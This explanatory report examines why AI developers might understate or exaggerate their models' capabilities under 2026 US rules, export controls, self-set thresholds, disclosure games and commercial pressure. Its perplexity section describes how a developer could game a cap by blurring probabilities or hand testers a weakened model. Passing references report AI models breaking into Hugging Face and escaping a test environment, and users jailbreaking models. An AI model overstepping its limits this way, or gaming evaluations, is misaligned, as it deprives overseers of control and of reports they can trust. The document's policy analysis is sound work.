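President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

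The scheme is voluntary, and the relevant section says that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licensing. A developer that doesn't want its model designated can choose not to ask, so it has no need to fake a low score. TechTarget questions whether the scheme will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or bid for their contracts. For them, staying out might cost more than taking part.

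The secrecy of the benchmark makes cheating harder for developers that do take part, because they can't easily aim just below a threshold they haven't seen. However, the order lets agencies share their assessments with developers, which would reveal roughly where the threshold is. Government testers also choose their own elicitation methods, so a developer can't lower the score by testing lazily. It would have to hand over a weakened copy of the model, which is far more deliberate than publishing a disappointing result.

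### Models that are never released

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer that keeps a model in-house never has to publish a transparency report on it. The quarterly summaries of internal risk are meant to cover such models, but Kwon and Casper note that companies don't have to include the test data behind the summaries, and that no independent party checks them. The laws also require a company's framework to cover reviews before a model goes into "extensive" internal use, but they don't define the word.

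Because of the revenue test, a company could also have the strongest model in the world without either state learning of it. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has released no model and presumably earns less than $500 million a year. If it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would still be a frontier developer under SB 53, which means it must report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it wouldn't have to send the state any summaries, and the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

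European law is less clear. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those that it develops and uses solely for scientific research. A model that designs experiments and also writes much of the company's product code doesn't obviously fall into either category, and the boundary between them is untested. Developers must provide a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, the main document is the company's general safety framework, although the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life.

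Kwon and Casper describe the underlying problem as circular. Regulators need information from companies to know which internal models to ask about, but only regulatory oversight could compel companies to provide it. Customers, journalists and outside researchers can examine a released model whether or not its developer cooperates, but they have no such access to an internal one. In other dangerous industries, regulators get involved earlier. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before they test a drug on people.

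The executive order has the same gap, because its access scheme applies only to models that a developer plans to release. The America First Policy Institute suggests three ways to close it. The government could extend the voluntary scheme to undisclosed models, compel companies to provide access to them, or require regular reports, perhaps monthly, with benchmark scores and the computing power devoted to internal use. Each measure would apply when a company has a model, at any stage of development, that matches or beats its existing best. That would stop a company from avoiding review by altering a model slightly or saying it didn't plan to release that version. The government would still have to rely on the company to run the benchmark honestly and on the right model.

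### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order disclaimed compulsory licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it could not provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, including Americans and its trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the controls, gives a detailed account that relies partly on a reportedly leaked copy of the letter.

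Lutnick reportedly acted after learning that users could jailbreak the models, bypassing the safeguards that limited hacking. Officials also worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic provide them to named partners and those partners' foreign employees, citing progress on safeguards and on reducing the risk of the models reaching adversaries. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after the public had been without it for 18 days.

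This episode discourages developers from showing how capable their models are. Anthropic lost its best products for more than two weeks, without warning, under a power that the executive order hadn't mentioned. The letter also named only the two models, which Anthropic had already released. According to some reports, a successor to Mythos finished training in late June with no controls on it, so foreign employees may have been free to use a stronger model than the restricted ones.

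But it isn't clear that understating the models' capabilities would have helped. The controls followed a demonstration that people could strip out the safeguards, and a modest description of the models at launch wouldn't have prevented that. Stronger safeguards might have, and progress on safeguards got the controls lifted. The episode therefore gives developers a reason to secure their models as well as a reason to hide what they can do.

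Anthropic's later conduct is also some evidence against the fear that the controls would lead American developers to hide their best work. Two months afterwards, it voluntarily disclosed Model 2, which was stronger than the restricted models. This is only one report from one company, and Anthropic may be unusual. A developer that hid a model in response to the controls would also be much harder to notice.

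### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Crossing its own threshold can burden a company more than crossing a legal one, because the company may have promised to strengthen its security, restrict access or hold back a release. Until recently, a company that ignored such a promise risked only embarrassment. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for not following its own framework. The fine gives companies some reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to write thresholds so vague that nobody can prove they crossed one.

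Companies can also change the threshold. SB 53 allows this as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. For a company close to a threshold it doesn't like, changing it is legal and easier than lying about test results.

Anthropic's August report reworded its thresholds in more detail. Mowshowitz found the new threshold for novel biological weapons narrower, since it considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried that the threshold ignores other routes to a weapon. The rewording may be innocent, because companies wrote their first thresholds before they had much experience of what they were trying to measure, and some of the wording was bound to need repair. Changes are suspicious when they come just as a model is about to cross the old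 threshold.

Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, Mowshowitz expects that any leading developer would revise the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. Mowshowitz also expects that a developer would treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hadn't. On this view, companies have less reason to understate capabilities than their frameworks imply, because a test result doesn't determine what they do next. It also means that outsiders can't use a company's published policy to predict what it will do, although making this possible was the policy's main purpose.

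### A cap on perplexity

A shared limit would remove each company's freedom to rewrite its own. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. This is a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model reads a passage of N words and gives the i-th word a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

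perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity, which means the cap would set a minimum perplexity for all models.

Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a single number that takes little compute to calculate and usually improves smoothly as models grow. It also doesn't depend on whether a tester found the right prompt. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that capping it would push developers towards more reinforcement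 learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

A developer could game a perplexity measure by blurring its model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a probability of 80 per cent each time, for a perplexity of 1.25. If the developer adds a step that lowers this probability to 50 per cent, the perplexity rises to 2 and the model looks much worse. But the correct word is still its first choice every time, so a user who always takes the first choice gets exactly the same answers. An inspector with access to the model's internals could find a step this crude. Reinforcement learning would be harder to object to, because it can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text, and developers already use it for good commercial reasons.

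Developers currently have strong reason to report low perplexity. A cap based on perplexity would give any company near the limit a reason to report higher perplexity instead, so the measure's past reliability is weak evidence that it would stay reliable once rules depended on it.

### When developers announce that they have crossed a line

Some companies have reported crossing a threshold, so the incentives to understate are not overwhelming. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of Astra, an upcoming model, after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and hacking. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), an automatically compiled newsletter, reported that Astra had crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

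The timing makes this somewhat less surprising. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so the company would have found it hard to play down their hacking ability, and a later leak would have been very damaging. In the rule's terms, p and F were both unusually high. The announcement also advertised Astra as an exceptionally strong model, although pausing development is an expensive way to advertise. Companies like to announce milestones. On 6 September, OpenAI said it had achieved its long-standing goal of an "automated research intern", but the forecasting company FutureSearch put only a 43 per cent chance on the claim meeting a strict definition.

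Anthropic went further in one respect when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, by applying stricter safeguards without having established that the model required them. The safeguards were meant for models that could substantially help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for this. The sceptical regulator of the last section would want developers to treat a lack of proof in this way, as a reason for caution. Taking precautions early also has a commercial benefit, since a company can release its model on time without waiting for slow tests to finish.

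Other developers report that they haven't reached their thresholds. According to FutureSearch, the model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's two thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch accepts this and gives a 31 per cent chance that the company will report crossing one by the end of 2027. The model card may well be right. Companies have different models and define their thresholds differently, so one company can honestly report being below its threshold while a rival with a similar model is above its own.

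By itself, though, the statement proves nothing, because a developer would publish the same words if it were hiding a crossing or if its testers had stopped too early. Its value as evidence depends on how often developers that cross a threshold admit it. Suppose a company is equally likely to be above or below its threshold. If companies above the threshold never admit it, a report of "not reached" leaves the probability that the company is above it at 50 per cent. If they admit it three times out of four, the report lowers that probability to 20 per cent. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is a reason to think that developers do sometimes admit it, at least at OpenAI and for hacking. Google DeepMind hasn't had to make the same choice in public about AI research, so its record provides much less evidence of what it would do.

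## Hiding progress from rivals

A developer may want to look weaker than it is even where no law or threshold applies, because its competitors read what it publishes. They may learn that something is possible, roughly how to do it, or how far behind they are. A rival that learns it is only slightly behind may work faster. According to Ding, OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A developer with a very large lead may instead benefit from revealing it, because rivals may give up.

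In the rule S − L > pF, S is now the harm that a better-informed rival would have done. Hiding progress from a rival usually just means withholding information. But a developer can't easily tell competitors one thing and the public another. If it plays down a model in public to avoid alarming a rival, it also misleads customers, researchers and any official who relies on its public statements.

### Copying, theft and sabotage

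News that a method works saves rivals the expense of finding out for themselves. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes two firms working on a two-stage project. A firm that finishes the first stage can disclose its result and profit from it, but the technology may then spill over to its rival, which can start the second stage at the same time. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that excessive rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs. The reward for winning in AI may be larger than in any previous race between companies.

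Publishing a model's test scores helps rivals copy it much less than publishing the methods used to build it. Rivals can also distill a model by training their own on its outputs, but understating its capabilities doesn't prevent this once they have access to those outputs. Fear of copying is therefore a good reason to keep methods secret or withhold a model, but not to understate how good it is.

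Fear of theft is a slightly better reason to hide progress, because thieves go after what they believe is valuable. A developer whose security is too weak to protect its best model has some reason to keep quiet about that model until it fixes the problem. It could even be wary of sending detailed reports to regulators, since those could be stolen too. But a regulator can usually judge a model's abilities without knowing where the developer stores it or how the developer trained it, so the developer can leave those details out and still report honestly what the model can do.

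States may hide their progress from rivals for fear of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a superpower wouldn't accept a large disadvantage in AI, and would disable a rival's threatening project rather than wait for it to succeed. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how attacks might escalate from hacking and corrupting models to destroying data centres or the supply of chips.

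A government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its developers' progress. Yet the stand-off is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work. A state that can't might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out a similar drawback of better security, which could make covert sabotage infeasible and leave missile strikes as the only credible threat. These are forecasts of how states would behave, and they matter mainly for internal models, since a foreign government can test a product on sale.

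### Why advanced laboratories warn less often

Ding's paper models a game in which a laboratory has found a dangerous ability in its own AI. The laboratory must decide whether to warn people who could defend against it, such as software companies that could patch a flaw. A competitor will also see the warning and may speed up its own work in response.

1. The laboratory privately learns whether its tests have produced verifiable evidence of danger, and it knows whether its research is advanced. Among laboratories with such evidence, a share q are advanced.
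2. It learns what a warning would cost in checking, redaction and coordination. This cost, k, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C.
3. If it has evidence, it either publishes a warning or stays silent. A warning proves the danger but reveals nothing directly about the laboratory's progress.
4. The rival sees the warning or the silence, and either keeps to its schedule or speeds up.

The laboratory gains b by giving a warning, either because defenders may prevent an accident that would also hurt the laboratory or because someone rewards it for reporting. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses K_H and a less advanced one loses K_L. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead. For the same reason, the rival gains more by chasing an advanced laboratory. After a warning, the rival speeds up only if it thinks the probability that the laboratory is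 advanced is at least u. Without a warning, the rival keeps to its schedule.

Let x be the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning. An advanced laboratory expects to lose K_H × x by warning, so it warns only if k is below b − K_H × x. It therefore warns with probability (b − K_H × x)/C, while a less advanced laboratory warns with probability (b − K_L × x)/C.

Suppose that q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1, b = 1 and C = 4. If the rival never reacted, both kinds of laboratory would warn 25 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of warnings would come from advanced ones. That is above 40 per cent, so the rival would want to react. But if it always reacted, no laboratory would gain by warning. The rival must therefore speed up only some of the time, just often enough that exactly 40 per cent of warnings come from advanced laboratories and it has no preference either way:

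0.6(1 − 2x) / [0.6(1 − 2x) + 0.4(1 − x)] = 0.4

The solution is x = 0.36, so the rival speeds up after 36 per cent of warnings. When a laboratory has evidence of danger, it warns about 7 per cent of the time if it is advanced and about 16 per cent if it is less advanced. Out of 1,000 laboratories with such evidence, 600 are advanced and about 43 of those warn, while about 64 of the other 400 do. The remaining 893 stay silent, and 143 of them would have warned if they had no rival to worry about.

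A worse outcome, in which no laboratory warns, is also possible with these numbers. If the rival is sure that only an advanced laboratory would warn, it will speed up after any warning, so no laboratory wants to warn. Ding thinks this outcome is fragile because less advanced laboratories have more to gain from warning, so a rival that hears an unexpected warning should guess that it came from one of them.

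Rewarding laboratories for warnings can also speed up the race. If b rises from 1 to 1.5, warnings become 50 per cent more common and the rival speeds up after 54 per cent of them instead of 36, so it speeds up more than twice as often overall. The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 40 per cent, so an official who looked only at the published warnings would see that there were more of them but not that the race had sped up. Ding shows that the warnings a laboratory chooses to give reduce the risk of an accident on balance if that lower risk is its only benefit from warning and it would also suffer from the accident. This is no longer guaranteed when the laboratory receives outside rewards for warning.

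The result depends heavily on K_H being larger than K_L, which is plausible but not certain. A laboratory with a secure lead might lose less from a rival's sprint than one barely in front. Real announcements also tend to reveal more than Ding's warnings do. When Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also published benchmark results, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone.

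Ding also assumes that the rival believes the evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers a rival that may not, since a laboratory could exaggerate a danger to make competitors slow down. In that case, selective disclosure damages trust, and a warning is most credible to a rival that could nearly verify the danger for itself. Such a rival is probably close behind, so it is also the one whose sprint the laboratory has most reason to fear.

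### Reporting in confidence

A laboratory that could warn defenders without its rival finding out would have less reason to stay silent. Ding adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders, so a report through it is worth less to the laboratory, say 0.8 instead of 1 in the example above. An advanced laboratory that reports in confidence then gives up 0.2 but avoids an expected loss of 2x. If x were above 10 per cent, every advanced laboratory would use the confidential channel. The rival would then know that public warnings came only from less advanced laboratories and would stop reacting to them. So x settles at 10 per cent.

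| | Public warnings only | With a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|
| Rival speeds up after a public warning | 36% | 10% |
| Advanced laboratories that report | 7% | 20%, half of them publicly |
| Less advanced laboratories that report | 16% | 22.5%, all publicly |
| Share of public warnings from advanced laboratories | 40% | 40% |

Defenders hear about far more dangers, and the rival speeds up less often. In Ding's own example, which uses different numbers, adding the channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. The benefit depends on the channel not leaking. If a laboratory expects its confidential reports to reach competitors within weeks, the first column applies again.

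This supports letting developers report to governments in private, as California does with its summaries of internal risk. Private reporting can also make it easier to give a regulator a low figure, but Ding's laboratories can't do that because they can only make verifiable reports or stay silent. Confidential channels should therefore work best for evidence that an official can check, such as a working attack on software, and worst for a company's general statement that its models are not very capable.

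### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. One difficulty is that a company could keep to the agreement in public and break it with a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

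In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how much this matters. In their model, two companies each choose a development speed between zero and one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below one. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Both can therefore be better off moving at speed g, which the paper calls pacing, than racing at full speed.

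Now suppose that each company sees the other's models only after a lag L, when they are deployed. A company that secretly starts racing moves at speed one while its rival continues at g, so by the time the rival notices, it has built a lead of

L × (1 − g)

If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival then starts racing too, but it can't go faster than the maximum, so it never catches up. A longer lag increases the gain from cheating, and cheating becomes worthwhile at a length Fudenberg and Koh call L*.

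The length of L* depends on how dangerous racing is. For illustration, suppose that a year of full-speed work raises a company's profit at a rate of 30 per cent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20 per cent, that both companies discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, and that g is one half. Suppose also that the yearly risk stays the same however far ahead of safety the companies get.

| Yearly risk of disaster once AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which both companies will pace |
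|---|---|
| below 5% | none |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 12 months |
| 8% | about 3 years |
| 15% or more | any lag |

In the top row, racing is so profitable compared with the danger that even perfect openness wouldn't stop it. In the bottom row, each company would pace itself no matter what its rival did, so it doesn't need to check on the rival. Visibility matters only in the rows between. OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months, which is short enough for pacing to survive at a risk of 6 per cent but not at 5.5. The profit figures are invented and much too rough to show which row real companies are in, but the table shows that small changes in perceived danger can decide whether pacing survives an ordinary release delay.

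Some of the simplifications probably make restraint look easier than it is. In the game, an internal model earns nothing until the company deploys it, but real developers use internal models to speed up their research, which makes secret racing more attractive. The game also assumes that internal models create no danger before deployment, which is doubtful after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. Finally, it assumes that the rival always discovers the truth after exactly the lag L. A real company could lengthen that lag by understating its internal models even after the normal delay, and competitors who suspected this might start racing without waiting for proof.

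Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. This makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. If each company expects the other to race, both will.

Modestly faster detection could be worse than no improvement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies whose decision to stop developing is permanent, and that learn of each other's decision after a random delay. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on its rival seeing it stop and doing the same. But if the delay is somewhat shorter, and each company is also moderately unsure that its rival is rational enough to stop at all, each is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped first,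 and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping early becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

### When openness makes a race safer

Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies might agree to go slowly. If they won't, knowing exactly how capable a rival is could make a race either calmer or more reckless. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares three kinds of race: those in which nobody knows anyone's capability, those in which each side knows only its own, and those in which each side knows its own and its rival's.

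Two states compete to build a powerful technology. Each starts with some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance, k, is its capability minus s. The winner then uses the technology, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The first state's chance of winning is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1 in performance, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and over 99 per cent if m is 50. Luck matters most when m is low, as it tends to be in the early stages of a new technology. When developers know which steps lead to success, m is high.

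Openness about capabilities helps when one side is far ahead, because the laggard sees that cutting corners on safety won't be enough to win, and the leader can be careful and still win. When the two are close, openness makes both cut corners. In the extreme case, the better performer always wins, and losing to the rival is nearly as bad as a disaster (0.9 on a scale where 1 means equally bad). A leader whose capability is 0.9 ahead then takes no risk, while a leader only 0.09 ahead sets its safety at 0.1, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

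Secrecy is dangerous in a different way, because a state that knows it is weak, and can't see that its rival is weak too, takes risks to move faster. Averaged over all possible gaps in capability, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness, m, passes 6. It is often safest for neither state to know even its own capability, since neither can then tell whether cutting corners would help, but a developer that tests its models can't arrange this.

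Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use the launch of Sputnik as their example of a close race that became public. The United States had known that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. He did so after the launch in October 1957, and the first American satellite flew four months later. A single case can't confirm the theory, and in a summary of the paper the three warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

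It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Developers can predict fairly well what more compute will bring, which suggests a high m, but they often lose a lead within months, so being ahead today may not settle who wins. The game also has only one round, and because it fixes in advance what each side knows, it can't explain why a state would choose secrecy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) raises the possibility that uncertainty about who is ahead could make countries more willing to keep to a moratorium on superintelligence. A country that knew it was winning would have more reason to refuse one.

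Openness therefore seems most likely to help where developers already want to slow down and need to check on each other. It is most likely to hurt where they are nearly level, have no prospect of an agreement, and believe a small lead would be enough to win.

### Showing a lead to discourage rivals

Some leading firms gain by revealing their progress. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) analyses two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm that has made the first one can prove it without giving away the technology, as SpaceX does by launching its rockets. The news discourages a rival that has not yet made a breakthrough, so it works less hard, but a rival that has also made one learns that the firms are level and works harder.

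The leader must therefore guess which kind of rival it faces. Kocourek finds that when breakthroughs take a long time, the leader reveals its success at once, because the rival is probably still behind. When breakthroughs come easily, the rival will soon catch up, and neither firm ever reveals anything. In intermediate cases, each firm would like the other to reveal first, because a firm that has heard its rival's news does better to keep its own success secret. According to Ding, newer work by Kocourek and Kováč (2026) also identifies when news of progress makes a rival stop its research. Ding also says that Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show both that a task is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. Evidence that the task is feasible encourages rivals, while evidence of the lead deters them, and firms disclose when deterrence is the stronger effect.

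These papers reach a different conclusion from Ding's because they make a different assumption about the rival's chances of catching up. In Ding's paper, the rival can still catch up, so it gains more from speeding up when the laboratory is advanced. If the lead were insurmountable, the rival would gain less from chasing an advanced laboratory than a less advanced one, and news of progress would discourage it. A developer therefore has reason to hide its lead if rivals could still catch up, and to reveal it if they couldn't.

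Most frontier developers' leads look contestable. Internal models may be a couple of months ahead of public ones, and competitors have repeatedly matched each other's releases. Developers in that position announce new results all the time, although Kocourek's reasoning implies that they should say little to each other. They may gain more from customers by announcing a result than they lose when rivals respond. A public result also reaches every competitor at once, so the same benchmark score might lead a small company to give up training frontier models and the second-largest one to bring forward its next training run.

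A patent race also ends, while AI developers compete for sales and investment every month with no obvious end. Kocourek notes that in Hörner's earlier model of an endless race, competition wasn't always fiercest when the firms were level. That weakens the argument for hiding a narrow lead in AI, though it doesn't establish what developers should do instead.

The best real-world evidence comes from drug companies, which must also decide whether to publish results that competitors will read. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) uses data on individual clinical trials to study how a company's research investment responds when a competitor discloses an interim success. Based on models of two-stage races, Zhang hypothesized that such news could deter or encourage the company, depending on how strong the competitor was. Kao (2025) found that a company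 became 13 per cent less likely to report its own trial results after regulators approved a competitor's drug. Companies seem to take rivals into account, but disclosure should deter rivals more in the drug industry than in AI, because drugs have strong patents and take years to develop.

Nobody has comparable data for AI. The games described here show what a calculating laboratory would do under stated assumptions, but they aren't evidence that any real laboratory has kept quiet for these reasons. It's also uncertain how rivals respond to an announcement. OpenAI widened access to its cybersecurity programme a week after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview, but the programme had been running since February, and Ding concedes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. To find out, researchers would need to know what OpenAI had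 planned before it heard the news.

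## Investors, customers and contracts

A developer that looks weak to its rivals usually looks weak to investors and customers too. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion wants to raise $20 billion by selling new shares, which would give the new investors 4 per cent of the company. If a modest account of its models leads them to value it at $450 billion, they get 4.44 per cent, and the extra 0.44 per cent costs the existing owners about $2.2 billion. That is more than 40 times the $50 million that a low rating saved the developer in the earlier example. Customers also want the best model, and researchers, who are scarce, want to work for the company that has it.

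### False claims about AI

These rewards tempt companies to exaggerate. Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, blames competitive pressure for "AI washing", or making false or inflated claims about a company's AI. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers, Delphia in Toronto and Global Predictions in San Francisco, with AI washing. Fortune (2024) reported that both had made false and misleading statements about their use of AI. Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Neither admitted or denied the charges, according to CFO Brew's *SEC cracks down on AI washing* (2024).

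Shareholders also sue over such claims. *AI-Washing Liability* (Sneider, 2026), a briefing for executives, reports 53 AI-related class actions up to mid-2025 and a median settlement of $11.5 million.

Sums like these wouldn't deter a frontier developer. If exaggeration raised the valuation in the example from $500 billion to $505 billion, the existing owners would gain about $200 million. A large developer would probably face a larger settlement, since damages grow with investors' losses, but its exaggeration would also be harder to prove. Investigators can check a firm's records to see whether it uses AI as it claims, but it is much harder to show that a company with a powerful model knowingly described it as slightly more powerful than it is.

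### The dispute over Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software. It gave access to Project Glasswing, a consortium that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations, so they could strengthen their code against attacks. It also published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling.

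Anthropic said it was delaying wide release because it still had to develop safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less risky model first, and eventually to make models as strong as Mythos widely available. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

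Sam Altman called Anthropic's Mythos announcement "fear-based marketing". He compared it to building a bomb, threatening to drop it, and selling shelters for $100 million to chosen customers. He also conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs one of Anthropic's main competitors, so he gains if customers doubt what Anthropic says.

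Some of the evidence supports him. Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails, only two months later, and Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see scaremongering in the company's launches. The consortium also included some of the world's largest software buyers. Anthropic and OpenAI held back releases in June at the government's request, and *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* similarly argues that a product officials consider too dangerous looks more valuable when it finally goes on sale.

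But Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to sell such models once it had better safeguards, so the later release fits its explanation too. In the meantime it gave up sales and paid for the consortium's access, which is an unusual way to sell expensive protection, although companies do give away samples. Software makers can also confirm whether a reported flaw is real, but the public couldn't check most of the flaws immediately because, as Ding notes, Anthropic disclosed the details of unpatched ones through a coordinated process.

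Altman's accusation is about Anthropic's motive, and an accurate warning can still be good marketing. Nothing in the dispute suggests that Anthropic believed the model was weaker or stronger than it claimed. Withholding a model can make its developer look stronger, so a company that wants to delay a release for safety reasons has no commercial need to understate the model's capabilities.

### Market reasons to look weaker

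Several commercial motives could push the other way, but there is little evidence that developers act on them.

| Possible benefit of looking weaker | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Customers don't resent getting the second-best model, or wait for the better one | Conjecture |
| Rivals are less eager to copy a model | Developers have a documented reason to fear copying; understating to prevent it is conjecture |
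| Competition authorities pay less attention | Conjecture |
| Plaintiffs have fewer statements to quote | Plaintiffs do quote developers; understating to prevent it is conjecture |
| The public is less alarmed about jobs | Conjecture |
| A rival doesn't expect the model held in reserve for its launch | Conjecture |

Anthropic told customers about both Mythos Preview and Model 2 when they couldn't buy either, which is some evidence against the first motive. Fear of copying is a reason to withhold a model, but not to understate its capabilities. Competition authorities look mainly at market share and at how a company treats its competitors, so a developer would gain little with them by hiding an unreleased model. Fear of alarming the public doesn't seem to restrain developers much either, since their leaders have publicly warned of far worse things than unemployment.

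Holding a model in reserve makes more commercial sense. Suppose a developer sells the best model, and this lead earns it $40 million a month. It has a better model in-house that would earn another $10 million a month. Releasing that model now would let rivals study it and overtake the developer a month sooner, which would cost the developer $40 million. The developer should wait if the next rival launch is three months away, because releasing now would earn only $30 million extra, but should release if the launch is six months away, because it would earn $60 million extra.

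Holding a model in reserve therefore benefits a developer only for short periods, and the developer usually only has to stay silent about it. Understating the model's capabilities would help only if a rival would otherwise improve its own product before launching it. This motive could explain why OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, but so could ordinary development and testing.

In July 2024, Fortune suggested a milder kind of understatement. OpenAI had rated itself as close to the second of five levels on its own scale of progress, which the article took as a sign that the company was not lagging but "not leaping ahead unnecessarily, either". The article was guessing at OpenAI's motive, but OpenAI did have a contract under which being too far ahead would have had large consequences.

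### The clause about artificial general intelligence

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some pre-AGI technologies. OpenAI defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system, and Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms would not cover it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*.

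The clause became valuable once Microsoft was building products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have kept its best systems for itself by declaring AGI early, and even the possibility gave it leverage in negotiations. Microsoft was better off if OpenAI declared AGI late or never. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft's money and computing power, so it had reason not to provoke Microsoft.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, argued in a 2024 lawsuit that this dependence would determine the board's decision. His complaint, quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, said the board would have "every reason to delay" finding that OpenAI had reached AGI. An extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Battle of the Tech Titans, Musk v. Altman* adds the allegations that Altman had hand-picked the new directors with Microsoft's blessing and that they lacked the expertise to judge whether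 OpenAI had reached AGI.

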